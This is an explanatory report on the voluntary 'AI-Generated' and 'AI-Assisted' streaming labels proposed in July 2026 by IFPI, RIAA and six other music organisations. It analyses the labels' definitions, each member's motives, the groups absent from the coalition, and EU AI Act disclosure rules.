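# The eight organisations behind the July 2026 AI music labels, and why they launched them

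## The announcement of 10 July 2026 and what the two labels mean

The AI music labels are two voluntary markers for sound recordings, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted". Eight organisations from the recorded music industry (the coalition) proposed them on 10 July 2026 for use on streaming services such as Spotify and Apple Music. A label on a track would show that generative AI, software that produces new audio, text or images after training on existing examples, was used in making the recording. The coalition said its aim was transparency for fans. How far the labels can serve that aim depends first on their definitions, because these determine which uses of AI listeners would learn about.

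The coalition set out the proposal in a joint press release, IFPI's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI*, datelined Washington, New York and London. In a joint statement, Vikki Oakley, chief executive of the global record industry body IFPI, and Mitch Glazier, chairman and chief executive of its American counterpart RIAA, said listeners want to know "whether and how" generative AI played a part in their music. They said human artistry matters a great deal to music lovers, so the labels would offer transparency that anyone could understand immediately and that services could easily apply at scale. They acknowledged that artists already use AI creatively in many ways, and said they expected to give fans more information as labelling spread.

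Glazier was more direct with the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story that day. He told the newspaper that many listeners don't object to AI music, provided they know whether a human took part in it, and that artists who want to use AI should be free to do so. Music Business Worldwide's *Record industry proposes AI labeling system for streaming platforms* quotes him as saying that transparency is "just the best way to have it both ways". Glazier, one of the coalition's two lead spokesmen, was presenting the labels as compatible with using AI in the studio, including at his own member companies.

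In the press release, the coalition also wrote that labelling supports compliance with changing legal requirements in different countries. It cited figures from the streaming services Deezer and Apple Music showing that AI music made up a large share of their new uploads. Both points are relevant to why the coalition acted when it did.

Its eight members are:

- IFPI, the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry
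- RIAA, the Recording Industry Association of America
- A2IM, the American Association of Independent Music
- WIN, the Worldwide Independent Network
- IMPALA, the European association of independent music companies
- the Recording Academy, which gives the Grammy Awards and appears in the press release as "The Grammys"
- SAG-AFTRA, the American union of actors, singers and other performers
- the Human Artistry Campaign, an international alliance of creative organisations concerned with AI

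Music Business Worldwide, a trade news site, at first followed the Journal's story and named only six bodies, leaving out WIN and IMPALA. The official releases name all eight, as does the site's fuller article, *Suno, sued by major labels, says ‘transparency is important’*. The news agency AFP also counted IFPI and RIAA plus six other groups, in a report that BNN Bloomberg ran as *Music industry launches AI-generated content labels* (2026). The press release of 10 July names WIN and IMPALA and includes a statement from the head of each, so they did not join late.

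### Recordings, compositions and the route to a listener

A song on a streaming service normally contains two works. The composition is the music together with any lyrics, and the sound recording is one performance of it, fixed in a file or on a disc. The U.S. Copyright Office's *What Musicians Should Know about Copyright* explains that the two follow different rules and commonly have different owners. The Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings* adds that a composition's author is generally the composer and the lyricist, while a sound recording's author is the performer, the producer who processes and fixes the sounds, or both. When a band covers an old song, it makes a new recording of an existing composition. The coalition's labels apply only to the recording.

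A record company finances, owns or markets sound recordings. Record companies are also called "labels", but here "label" always means the AI marker on a track. The three largest record companies, Universal Music Group, Sony Music and Warner Music Group, are known as the majors, and those that the majors do not own are known as independents.

A record company usually sends its recordings and their data to streaming services through another company, called a distributor. Spotify tells musicians to use a distributor to get their music onto the service, and says that a signed artist's record company probably already works with one. This data, known as metadata, includes the title, credits and similar information. If a track's metadata is wrong, Apple contacts the distributor. Listeners therefore see what someone earlier in the supply chain entered, and an AI disclosure is entered in the same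 way.

Music companies already have a technical format for disclosing AI use. DDEX is the standards body whose message formats carry metadata between them. According to a document published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, DDEX has updated some of its standards so that a sender can indicate whether AI systems generated the music totally, partially or not at all. The coalition proposed the public-facing part of such a system, a pair of icons with agreed meanings that services could display. DDEX's formats also have a value for "no AI", but the coalition proposed no icon for it.

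### The two definitions

A recording is AI-Generated when generative AI produced "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements". The coalition gave three examples:

- AI generated the lead vocal performance.
- AI generated a key instrumental performance.
- The music came entirely from a prompt, that is, from the instruction a user gives to an AI tool.

The word "or" joins the examples in the press release, so any one of them is sufficient.

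A recording is AI-Assisted when humans substantially created it and it expresses human creativity, but generative AI supplied "some expressive elements". For this label, the coalition also requires that humans performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments.

The suggested icon for AI-Generated is a black tile with "AI" in white capitals, and the one for AI-Assisted is a white tile with "ai" in lower case. Only colour and capitalisation distinguish the icon for a wholly synthetic track from the icon for a human band with a little AI help. Both would appear on tracks much as the "explicit" marker for strong language does now. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here* compared them with the older Parental Advisory sticker on albums. Oakley and Glazier called the labels "immediately understandable", but the press release cites no test with listeners to support this.

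The system does not cover lyrics, composition, music videos or cover art "at this point". The coalition wrote that it had designed the labelling to evolve, so these could be added later.

The AI-Generated label covers more than its name suggests. In the body of the press release, the coalition described the labels as a way to tell "wholly AI recordings" from those in which human artists used AI in limited ways. But the definition of AI-Generated also includes a recording with a human singer and one key part generated by AI. The upload figures in the press release cover a narrower set of tracks than the label does. Apple Music's figure is for tracks that are "100% AI", and Deezer's, as Music Business Worldwide explains, is for fully AI-generated tracks. If everyone declared honestly, more tracks would carry the AI-Generated label than these figures count, but nobody has measured how many more.

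The coalition set no minimum for "some expressive elements", which could mean a choir throughout the chorus or two seconds of synthetic strings. Using software only to remove noise or balance volume presumably requires no label, since it adds nothing expressive, but the coalition published no list of exempt tools.

The coalition called the labels voluntary, but its press release did not specify who would apply them. The Journal reported that artists, record companies and distributors flag the use of AI themselves, and both Music Business Worldwide and RightsTech's *Record Companies Push to Label AI Songs on Streaming Platforms* (2026) repeat this. The alternative to this self-declaration is platform detection, in which a streaming service analyses the audio and reaches its own conclusion, as Deezer does. The coalition announced no method for checking a declaration and no penalty for a false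 one. A missing label may therefore mean that the musicians used no generative AI, or only that nobody declared it.

The coalition promised that the labels would be available "in the near future" but gave no date. No streaming service was among the signatories. The eight organisations committed to working with streaming services, distributors, aggregators and standards bodies to implement the labels. In August, Spotify asked artists to disclose AI use, as Carman (2026) reported in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*, and Apple Music promised AI labels for later in the year, according to Stereogum's *Apple Music Will Also Now Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026).

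### Applying the definitions to five recordings

If someone types a sentence into a music generator and uploads the result, the track is AI-Generated, since this is one of the coalition's own examples. The label still applies if the user wrote the lyrics and the tool did the rest, because lyrics don't count in either direction and an AI voice sings the lead. It also seems to apply if the user generates forty versions and spends a week splicing the best parts together. An AI-generated lead vocal is sufficient by itself, even if selecting and editing count as human creative elements.

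If a singer writes and sings a song but uses an AI generator for the lead piano part, the song counts as AI-Generated under the coalition's wording, because AI produced a key instrumental performance. It gets the same black tile as a song made from a one-sentence prompt. Most people would probably guess that it is AI-Assisted, but that label requires humans to perform the primary instruments.

The example goes further than the general rule it is supposed to illustrate, because it is far from obvious that one piano part is "the primary portion" of the creative elements in a song that a human wrote and sang. The coalition did not say which prevails if the example and the rule conflict. It also did not define "key" or "primary", or say whether they mean the same thing. This makes it unclear how to label a recording of a human rapping over an AI-made beat. The recording looks AI-Generated because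 the beat is most of what accompanies the voice, but the rapper could argue that the vocal performance is the creative core of a rap record.

The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) already uses the coalition's definitions to decide which songs can chart. From the chart dated 31 August 2026, it excludes wholly AI-generated tracks and keeps those in which AI has a supporting role (ARIA, 2026). Its chart guidance reproduces both definitions almost verbatim and adds nothing on borderline cases, so whether a piano part is "key" could affect whether a song can chart in Australia.

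**Human players with AI backing vocals.** A band plays its own instruments and its singer takes the lead, while AI supplies the harmonies. The recording is AI-Assisted, because humans performed everything the condition requires and backing vocals fit naturally under "some expressive elements". Vondran Legal, an American law firm, says on its blog that the same label "probably" applies when an independent musician uses AI to help make backing vocals, drum grooves, orchestration or guitar solos. Backing vocals don't need that qualification, but guitar solos may need a stronger one, since in much rock music a listener would call the solo a key instrumental performance.

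A recording of a human singing AI-written lyrics gets no label if humans also played and produced the music without generative AI. The coalition excluded both lyrics and composition by name. AI could write the words, melody and chords, and if a human band performed the song, the track would look the same on a streaming service as one written without AI. A fan who wants to know "whether and how" AI was involved in a song therefore can't learn from the labels whether a person or AI wrote it.

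Apple Music's "transparency tags", which predate the coalition's announcement, do cover the composition, as well as the track, artwork and music video. AI-generated lyrics fall under the composition tag, according to MusicRadar's *We believe labels and distributors must take an active role in reporting*, so a song could need an Apple tag but no coalition label. The coalition did not say why it left composition out. One plausible reason, though only a guess, is that its members deal mainly with recordings. Record companies own recordings and know how they were made, while compositions often belong to other people, and none of the eight organisations primarily represents songwriters or music publishers. The coalition's phrase "at this point" suggests that it may revisit this.

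**A real singer's voice, recreated by AI with consent.** This is the hardest of the five. The country singer Randy Travis has limited speech because of health problems. For "Where That Came From", a production team recorded another singer and used AI to make the vocal sound like Travis. In an interview on a Library of Congress blog (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office treated the record as a good example of assistive use. The Office asks whether AI enhances human expression or is the source of the expressive choices. On the Travis record, the other singer made those choices when he sang.

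The coalition's definitions do not mention voice conversion, so an artist could honestly declare this recording under either label. It could be AI-Assisted because a human sang the lead vocal in the studio, with its timing and phrasing, and AI changed the timbre. But one could equally call it AI-Generated, since an AI model produced the voice that listeners hear. If the team had built the vocal without a human singer, only AI-Generated would fit, whether or not Travis approved.

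SAG-AFTRA, one of the eight, uses more precise language in its contract for sound recordings. An appendix, the *Artificial Intelligence Agreement*, defines a "Digital Voice Replica" as, among other things, a vocal clone used "in lieu of the Artist actually performing". This separates the sound of a person's voice from that person's performance, a distinction that might matter to someone listening to the Travis record. The coalition did not adopt this distinction. Its AI-Assisted condition refers to "humans" performing the lead vocal, but does not require the human to be the artist named on the track.

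The definitions also leave out consent. Under SAG-AFTRA's contract, as summarised in the union's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025), a record company needs the artist's consent before it releases a recording with a replica of the artist's voice. The consent must be clear and conspicuous, in a separate document, with reasonably specific details of the intended use. The icon would not show whether the artist had consented, so approved and unapproved voice clones would qualify for the same label, provided someone declares them. The law firm Venable (2026) lists "authorized voice" as a separate term alongside "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated", and argues that information about permissions should stay attached to a work as it moves between companies. A separate field for permissions would provide this information, but the coalition's proposal does not include one.

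### Licensed and unlicensed tools

The labels classify a recording by how much of it AI made and which parts. They don't show whether the AI tool was licensed, meaning that its maker had permission to train it on the music it learned from, even though this is a central question for the record companies and several of them are in court over it.

IFPI, the coalition's leading member, did include such a test in its rules for music charts. On 30 July, less than three weeks after the label announcement, IFPI (2026) published principles for official charts that exclude works from unauthorised AI models. The German broadcaster DW reported that, to qualify, an AI-assisted recording must remain substantially human-made and must have used lawful and authorised AI services. The "ai" label does not show fans whether a track has failed this test.

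There is a case for keeping labelling separate from copyright. When ARIA (2026) welcomed the labels, its chief executive, Annabelle Herd, distinguished labelling, which gives fans transparency, from copyright, which gives creators consent and payment, including for the training of AI models. It is also difficult to show with an icon whether an AI tool is licensed, because one record company may license a tool while another does not. Universal and Sony are suing the music generator Suno for training on their recordings without permission, while Warner, once a plaintiff in the same case, settled in November 2025 and licensed its music to the company.

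## The eight organisations, their members and their reasons for joining

Universal, Sony and Warner all belong to the RIAA, according to Music Business Worldwide's *As AI booms, campaign defending ‘irreplaceable role of human artistry’*. The RIAA, one of the coalition's two lead organisations, therefore represents companies that have made opposite decisions about Suno. The rest of the coalition is even more varied and includes small European record companies, session singers, the songwriters and engineers of the Recording Academy, and a campaign whose members include photographers' and baseball players' associations.

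Each organisation described itself in notes to the July press release, IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026). The sizes below come from those notes, except IMPALA's, which comes from the trade magazine Music Week.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| IFPI | Record companies worldwide | More than 8,000 companies |
| RIAA | Record companies in the United States, including the majors | Several hundred companies |
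| A2IM | Independent record companies operating in the United States | More than 600 companies |
| WIN | Trade associations of independent music companies worldwide | "Thousands" of companies, through their associations |
| IMPALA | Independent music companies in Europe | More than 6,000 companies |
| Recording Academy | Songwriters, performers, producers, engineers and other music professionals | 30,000 people |
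| SAG-AFTRA | Actors, singers, recording artists, broadcasters and other media workers | About 160,000 people |
| Human Artistry Campaign | Organisations in music, journalism, photography, sport and other fields | More than 180 organisations in 34 countries |

Adding these numbers together would count many companies and people twice. Some are also poor measures of how many members work in music. SAG-AFTRA's 160,000 members include puppeteers, stunt performers and news writers, and the union gave no separate figure for singers. RIAA's reported size seems to vary by source, since Music Business Worldwide put it at over 1,600 companies in 2023.

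### IFPI and RIAA

IFPI describes its work as defending record producers' rights, arguing for the worth of recorded music and finding more ways to use it commercially. RIAA does similar work in the United States, where it also monitors legislation, researches consumers and awards Gold and Platinum certificates for sales and streams. Both associations serve businesses that earn money from recordings. Individual musicians can't join either, though many have contracts with member companies.

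By July 2026 their shared position on AI was more than three years old. Both were listed as members when the Human Artistry Campaign launched in March 2023, and RIAA published the campaign's seven principles in *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023). In the first principle, the campaign places AI in a line of useful inventions from piano rolls to drum machines, and accepts that it will help musicians too. In the third, it demands that AI developers get permission and a licence before they train on copyrighted works. Glazier said in the same release that recent AI developments were remarkable, but that "we have seen the costs before of rushing heedlessly forward".

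His remarks to the Wall Street Journal in July 2026, about fans who enjoy AI music and artists who want to use it, fit the first of those principles. The lawsuit against Suno shows that the demand for licences also remained. But Oakley and Glazier did not mention licences or payment in their joint statement for the labels, and spoke only about what fans want to know.

A company that owns recordings by human artists has a commercial reason to help listeners tell those recordings from synthetic ones, since both compete for the same plays. Neither IFPI nor RIAA gave this reason in the press release, but one of the independents' associations had stated it in writing less than two weeks earlier.

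### The independents: A2IM, WIN and IMPALA

The heads of A2IM and WIN both emphasised trust in their launch statements. Ian Harrison, A2IM's chief executive, said the bond between artists and fans "still runs on trust", which depends on people knowing what is real. Noemí Planas, WIN's head, said that true connections and trust are everything, and that clear labelling gives fans the transparency they deserve. Neither said what they expected fans to do with the information.

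A2IM had approached AI mainly as a question of bargaining power. Its previous chief executive, Richard Burgess, said at the Human Artistry Campaign's launch that AI was "a wonderful tool", but that musicians would not sit by while "Big Tech" once again set the rules. In May 2026 A2IM backed the Protect Working Musicians Act, an American bill that would let independent artists negotiate collectively with streaming services and AI companies. A report on the website of the bill's sponsor, Congresswoman Deborah Ross, quoted Harrison as saying that the growth of AI and "the continued dominance of a handful of streaming giants" had made it urgent. Ross thought the bill would struggle to pass this year. The labels address the same fear as the bill, that small companies and their artists will go unnoticed among everything else on a streaming service, though they would not give A2IM's members any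 of that bargaining power.

WIN, whose members are trade associations, had directly asked for labels in its *Principles for Generative AI*. It drew up the principles after what it described as extensive consultation with independents around the world. One principle is that content made with "full or partial AI input" needs clear labelling, to promote public trust and informed consumer choice. Another is that AI-generated content should carry labels or watermarks (signals hidden in the file itself). WIN also wanted anyone training a model on music to get explicit permission first, and wanted the law to require AI developers to keep records of their training data.

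Planas cited these principles when she welcomed the July labels. "Full or partial" input corresponds well to the labels AI-Generated and AI-Assisted. But WIN's principle applies to any content, while the coalition's system applies only to recordings, so a song with AI-written lyrics would need a label under the principle but not under the coalition's system. Planas also connected labelling with a "safety-first approach". In WIN's principles, safety largely means protecting people from deepfakes and other misuse of their identity, but the coalition's icons don't show whether a person consented to the use of their identity.

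#### IMPALA's "quality mark"

IMPALA had by far the most detailed plan for what labels should do. Its members are mostly small. According to IMPALA's *Human Artistry Campaign Adds 25+ New Members* (2023), 99% of Europe's music companies are small, micro or medium businesses or self-releasing artists, and the independents account for more than 80% of new releases. At the end of June 2026, after a two-month review, IMPALA's board adopted a Digital Music Plan with five priorities. The third is labelling, and the fourth is stopping fraud and "AI dilution".

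The plan, IMPALA's *One billion subscribers and counting* (2026), uses the word provenance, meaning where a piece of music comes from and who made it. IMPALA compares this with the way food and wine producers use origin as a selling point. It wants streaming services to distinguish:

- music by artists signed to a record company, whether independent or major
- music that artists release themselves
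- library material, which is stock music for uses such as film and advertising
- AI-generated music, including which tool produced it

Under this scheme, a musician who never uses AI would carry a different tag depending on whether a record company had signed them. IMPALA argues that such a system would be a "quality mark" and help services promote independent music. Its president, Francesca Trainini, told Music Week that good standards would become the basis for new discovery tools, licensing arrangements and commercial opportunities. The plan describes the project as "a commercial imperative as well as a technical exercise".

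In the section on dilution, IMPALA explains what should happen once a track has been identified. It splits "materially" AI-generated music in two, according to the tool:

1. If the tool was unlicensed, IMPALA considers the track infringing. Services should block the upload, pay nothing for it and keep it out of discovery systems.
2. If the tool was licensed, services may carry the track with a label, in a separate space, with a way for listeners to filter it out. It should not appear in recommendations or share in music royalties.

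IMPALA treats definitions and consequences as parts of the same task. The definitions have to come first, because a service can't exclude AI-generated music from royalties until someone has decided which recordings count as AI-generated. The July definitions give a first answer, but they don't provide the name of the tool, which IMPALA also needs because a service couldn't sort tracks into the two groups without it.

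IMPALA's plan is the clearest evidence of an economic purpose among the eight, because it is a member's own published policy rather than a critic's guess. It shows what IMPALA wanted from labelling in June, but not that the other seven wanted the same. The July press release contains no proposal about royalties or recommendations. IMPALA itself objects to unlicensed and unlabelled AI music, not to the technology. Its plan leaves record companies and artists free to work with licensed AI models, and IMPALA welcomes experiments with AI features for fans if the artists consent.

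The plan also notes growing calls for regulation, including quotas for European music, taxes on streaming and compulsory payment schemes for AI. IMPALA hopes that successful cooperation within the industry will "keep regulation to a minimum". That hope applies to all five of the plan's priorities, including climate targets and artists' pay, so it is weak evidence of why the labels in particular were launched. The plan is one of the tasks in a work programme that IMPALA runs with EU co-funding.

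Helen Smith, IMPALA's executive chair, referred to the plan in her launch statement, calling the labels "an important initial step" towards a provenance system that the industry could embrace "with pride as a quality mark". IMPALA had already explained the purpose of such a system. Smith's colleagues at A2IM and WIN presented the labels as a way to keep listeners' trust.

### The Recording Academy and SAG-AFTRA

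The Recording Academy signed the announcement as "The Grammys", a name it now uses for a wider group of organisations. Recording Academy's *Changes Reflect Annual Member-Driven Process And Today's Growing Music Ecosystem* (2026) lists the Academy, its Latin counterpart, the charity MusiCares, the Grammy Museum and the Latin Grammy Cultural Foundation. The figure of 30,000 members covers the whole group.

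Since the 2024 awards, the Recording Academy has had to decide how much AI a Grammy-winning record may contain. Under its current rule, in the *Grammy Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026), only human creators can win. A work with no human authorship is ineligible in every category. A work with some AI material can enter if its human contribution is "meaningful and more than de minimis", which the Academy defines as more than something "so minor as to merit disregard". The human contribution must also be relevant to the category, so a songwriting award requires human authorship in the music or lyrics, and a performance award requires it in the performance. Anyone whose contribution consists of AI material can't receive a Grammy for it.

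Harvey Mason jr., the chief executive, told Variety in 2023 that there would be no award for "an AI computer or someone who just prompted AI". MyJoyOnline republished the article.

The Grammy rule and the coalition's labels can give different results for the same song, because the Academy considers what the human did in each role, which neither icon can show. If a songwriter writes a song alone and releases it with an AI-generated lead vocal, the recording would carry the AI-Generated label, but the song could still compete for a songwriting award because a person wrote it. If a human band performs a song that AI wrote, the recording would carry no label and the band could enter a performance category, but the song would be ineligible for a songwriting award.

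Under its rules, the Academy can also demand more information from whoever submitted an entry, and disqualify the entry if it lacks enough human authorship. The labels have no such check, although a Grammy entry and a label would both start from what the music's makers choose to disclose.

In July, Mason was the only leader to describe labelling mainly as something artists do. He said that artists and fans deserve a clear way to communicate "how and when" AI is used, and that "giving artists the ability to tell that story" strengthens trust. This makes sense for an organisation whose members include producers and engineers, many of whom may use AI tools and prefer to explain that use rather than hide it. But the labels convey little of that story, because an artist can only choose between two icons or declare nothing. Neither icon identifies which part of a song used AI, such as a string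 arrangement in the second verse.

#### What SAG-AFTRA already had in its contract

SAG-AFTRA is the only one of the eight that negotiates pay and conditions for performers. It reached a new agreement, the 2024 Sound Recordings Code, with Warner, Sony, Universal and Disney's music group. Members approved it with a 97.69% vote, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Contract with Groundbreaking A.I. Protections and 26.3% Compounded Wage Increase Approved*, and it runs until 31 December 2026.

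Besides requiring consent for voice replicas, the contract defines "artist" and "singer" as humans only. A record company must usually get new consent for each project, though an entire album counts as one project. It must also pay for the replica. Artists who earn royalties receive what their own contracts provide, while for session singers SAG-AFTRA set a minimum of three "sides", a unit of pay for recording work.

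Separate terms cover synthetic voices, which sound human but not like any particular person. If a record company uses one in place of singers it would otherwise have hired, it must pay streaming royalties into a fund for performers, as though a human had sung. If it licenses the track for another medium, such as a film, it must report this and, if the union asks, negotiate over further payment. This last duty expires at the end of 2026.

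Under the SAG-AFTRA agreement, the payment for synthetic voices applies only to recordings that US copyright law protects, which may limit it considerably. The Human Artistry Campaign and WIN both hold that purely machine-made output should have no copyright. If the law takes the same view, a track made entirely from a prompt would not qualify for the payment, which would mainly cover recordings that combine a synthetic singer with human work.

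The coalition left open which studio tools are too ordinary to need a label, but the same agreement contains a partial answer. The union and the record companies listed technologies that companies may keep using in the traditional way, including the pitch-correction programs Auto-Tune and Melodyne and the recording programs Logic and Pro Tools. They also exempted established ways of cleaning up and separating tracks. The coalition could have used this list in its own definitions, since SAG-AFTRA and the majors had already agreed on it.

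Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, gave the most guarded of the launch statements. He said transparency is essential but "only the beginning", and restated the union's principle that nobody should use AI to replace, imitate or exploit artists without consent and fair compensation. The labels require neither. They could still help the union, because an AI-Generated icon on a record company's release might alert it to a synthetic vocal for which the company owes money. Crabtree-Ireland didn't make this argument. He was speaking less than six months before the end of a contract whose AI terms both sides had agreed to revisit, so he had good reason not to let labels be treated as a substitute for consent and compensation.

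### The Human Artistry Campaign

The last of the eight, the Human Artistry Campaign, is an alliance of organisations. It launched at the South by Southwest festival in Texas on 16 March 2023 with more than 40 members, including trade unions, authors' groups and the players' associations of three American sports leagues. Accounts of who founded it differ slightly. Music Business Worldwide's *Human Artistry Campaign* describes a coalition formed by RIAA and NMPA, the American music publishers' association. The Recording Academy says it launched the campaign with RIAA, NMPA, SAG-AFTRA and SoundExchange, which collects digital royalties for performers and record companies. Cooke (2023), in *UK Music signs up to the Human Artistry Campaign*, says more broadly that the American music industry led it at first.

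All three accounts describe the American music business as central, and both that name founders include RIAA. The launch release that RIAA published lists the campaign's members but not its funders or budget, so it is unclear whether RIAA or anyone else pays a larger share than the rest.

The campaign's work is mostly political. Its lead spokesperson and lobbyist, Moiya McTier, has spent considerable time with members of Congress, according to the speakers' agency WWSG. She has discussed two bills with them, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas of people and the TRAIN Act on disclosing training data. In January 2026 the campaign also got hundreds of creators to back a declaration against unlicensed AI training, according to Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026).

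Labelling has been part of the campaign's programme from the beginning. Its sixth principle is that content made solely by AI should carry a label "describing all inputs and methodology used to create it", to let consumers choose and to protect creators and rightsholders. At the July launch, McTier said that transparency was a core principle of the campaign and that the proposal "delivers on that promise".

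The July system delivers part of the 2023 principle. It covers more recordings than the principle did, because it includes music that humans made with some help from AI, but it provides much less information about each one. A label listing all inputs would show listeners and lawyers which recordings an AI tool was trained on. The coalition's icon shows only that AI was involved and roughly how much. The change is understandable, since a musician who uses an AI tool usually doesn't know what it was trained on, but it removes the part of the original principle that was most useful to rightsholders.

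### How many separate interests?

The other seven organisations were all members of the Human Artistry Campaign by April 2023, according to a list IMPALA published. Five were members at its launch, and WIN and IMPALA joined within weeks. The campaign's signature in July 2026 therefore partly duplicated theirs. McTier thanked the organisations that "pulled together" the proposal, which suggests that others did most of the drafting.

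The independents' associations overlap too. WIN files an interview with A2IM's chief executive under "Members" on its website, and includes the Human Artistry Campaign in a list of AI initiatives its associations support. IMPALA directs its members to WIN's AI principles. An American independent could easily be counted in both A2IM's total and WIN's, and perhaps in IFPI's or RIAA's, since RIAA has small and medium-sized members.

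Five of the eight organisations are associations of record companies or groups of such associations. Two represent individuals, and one is an alliance that includes the other seven. Together they represent roughly three separate interests, those of the large record companies, the independent ones, and the people who write, perform and produce music.

All record companies have some reason to want their recordings clearly distinguished from AI-generated ones. Large and small companies disagree about many other things that don't depend on AI, especially how streaming money is divided. In its plan, IMPALA objects to the minimum number of plays that some services require before they pay for a track, because the withheld money goes to those who already receive the most. IMPALA also wants services to offer all rightsholders the same terms.

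Performers share the companies' worry about synthetic competition, but they also worry about how the companies themselves will use AI. Licensing a catalogue to an AI developer or releasing a track with a synthetic singer may benefit a record company while performers lose work. SAG-AFTRA's contract exists because the union did not want to leave those decisions to the companies it bargains with. The union sometimes allies with companies too, as it does with A2IM, an association of companies, on the Protect Working Musicians Act.

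The agreement on the labels has some significance because the organisations' interests differ so much. A scheme that served only the majors would have had trouble attracting a union that was about to negotiate with them. But agreeing also required little of them, because the labels are voluntary, no member had to give way on licences, consent or pay, and each could describe the result in its own terms: trust for A2IM and WIN, a quality mark for IMPALA, the artist's story for the Academy and a first step for SAG-AFTRA.

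### Who was not among the eight

The coalition didn't say in its press release whom it had invited. It named no streaming service, distributor or AI company as a backer, although the labels depend on streaming services and distributors and largely concern AI companies' products. Several distributors have, however, joined two of the coalition's members, WIN and IMPALA, in a commitment to fight streaming fraud, the use of artificial plays to collect royalties or raise a track's ranking. Three days after the announcement, Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support — and Hesitation* (2026) described the first reactions as support for more transparency along with further debate.

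At the event for the Protect Working Musicians Act in May, the singer Tift Merritt, who co-chairs the Artist Rights Alliance, said that Spotify had "no interest in labeling AI content" because more content keeps people on the service for longer. This is a critic's account from before the labels existed, and it doesn't explain why Spotify was missing from the July launch. IMPALA's June plan is more favourable to Spotify, listing the AI disclosures in its song credits among the useful work already under way.

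Music publishers and songwriters' societies were not named either. Many of them belong to the Human Artistry Campaign, including NMPA, the International Confederation of Music Publishers and the American societies ASCAP, BMI and SESAC, which collect royalties for performances and broadcasts of songs. Their membership connected them indirectly to the announcement, but it doesn't show that each of them approved the labels.

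Publishers and songwriters did not generally object to labelling either. The British publishers' association, the MPA, says in *Artificial Intelligence & Music* that "music generated by AI should be labelled as such". The German society GEMA (2024), which represents songwriters and publishers, wants AI providers to tell users whether they are dealing with AI. If anything, these groups would have reason to ask for a broader system, because the July labels leave out their members' part of a song. None of them has published a reason for not being among the eight organisations.

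Some artists' groups were missing too. SAG-AFTRA thanked the Music Artists Coalition, the Black Music Action Coalition and Songwriters of North America for supporting it in the negotiations over its 2024 contract. All three belong to the Human Artistry Campaign, but none signed the July announcement in its own name. Their absence can mean little, since ARIA, the Australian record industry body, wasn't one of the eight either, yet it welcomed the labels the same day and its chief executive called them "a practical, proactive step".

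The most striking absence among the signatories is the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), which had been in the Human Artistry Campaign since its launch. The AFM represents musicians in the United States and Canada and has more than 80,000 members, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026). The coalition's definitions depend partly on who or what played the instruments, so they describe the work that AFM members do. SAG-AFTRA's AI agreement, by contrast, deals only with voices.

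No source gives a reason for this, and AFM's relations with the majors were poor at the time for reasons unrelated to AI labels. In June 2026 it sued Universal and Warner. According to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*, the union claims that they licensed recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them, in breach of their union contract. AFM's *Human Made Human Paid* identifies the AI companies as Suno and Udio. On 20 October the union launched a campaign, also called Human Made Human Paid, two weeks before it was due to resume contract talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records. It wants consent before anyone uses its members' work to develop AI, credit for the musicians whose work trained a model, and payment when record companies license their recordings.

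## Laws on AI disclosure and the example of the Parental Advisory sticker

In the July press release, IFPI and the other seven organisations gave one reason for the labels besides transparency for fans: labelling "supports compliance with evolving requirements across jurisdictions". They did not name a law. Two obvious candidates are Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, whose rules on AI-made content began to apply 23 days after the labels were announced, and the AI Labeling Act, a bill that three American senators had announced 15 days before the labels.

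### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 50, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) show how the Commission expects national authorities to treat a song, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

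Article 50 places two duties on providers, the companies that develop an AI system and offer it under their own name. They must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot. They must also mark what their systems generate in a form that software can read, such as a watermark, and give people a way to detect the mark. Only the marking duty matters much for recordings, and in music it falls on firms such as Suno. The Commission uses a song as an example of generated content and counts instrumental music as audio. The duty applies even if the generated audio becomes only part of a recording. If a band adds a string part from an AI generator to its own recording, the generator should already have marked the strings.

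Providers don't have to mark standard editing or changes that don't substantially alter the original. The Commission's examples include noise reduction, equalisation and dynamic range compression, which evens out loud and quiet passages. These examples give sound engineers more guidance than the coalition's definitions do.

A different duty applies to deployers, the people and businesses that use an AI system professionally. They must disclose any deep fake, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The audience must be able to see or hear the disclosure, so a watermark that only software can read is not enough. Someone who regularly earns money from recordings that clone a singer's voice is a deployer, though someone who makes them purely for fun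 is not. The duty also covers American record companies if they expect people in the EU to hear the AI output.

Streaming services that only host other people's recordings are not deployers. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and disclosures, but Article 50 doesn't require them to.

#### Music that imitates a real artist

The Commission lists AI-generated music "resembling the individual style of existing artists" as an example of an artistic deep fake. This example is broad because it refers to an artist's style, not only to a cloned voice.

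The rules are lighter for artistic deep fakes. The deployer must still disclose that AI made or altered the work, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment of it. For a song, this presumably means that the disclosure doesn't have to interrupt the music. It must be easy to notice, however, and the Commission rules out information hidden under layers of menus. An icon beside the title would probably be enough, but a note that listeners see only if they open the song's credits might not be.

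An AI singer that imitates nobody in particular is harder to classify. The Commission interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, and mentions realistic AI-generated personas and voices. An invented singer whom a record company presents as a real person could therefore be a deep fake, though the Commission gives no musical example. A piano instrumental made from a prompt is even harder to classify.

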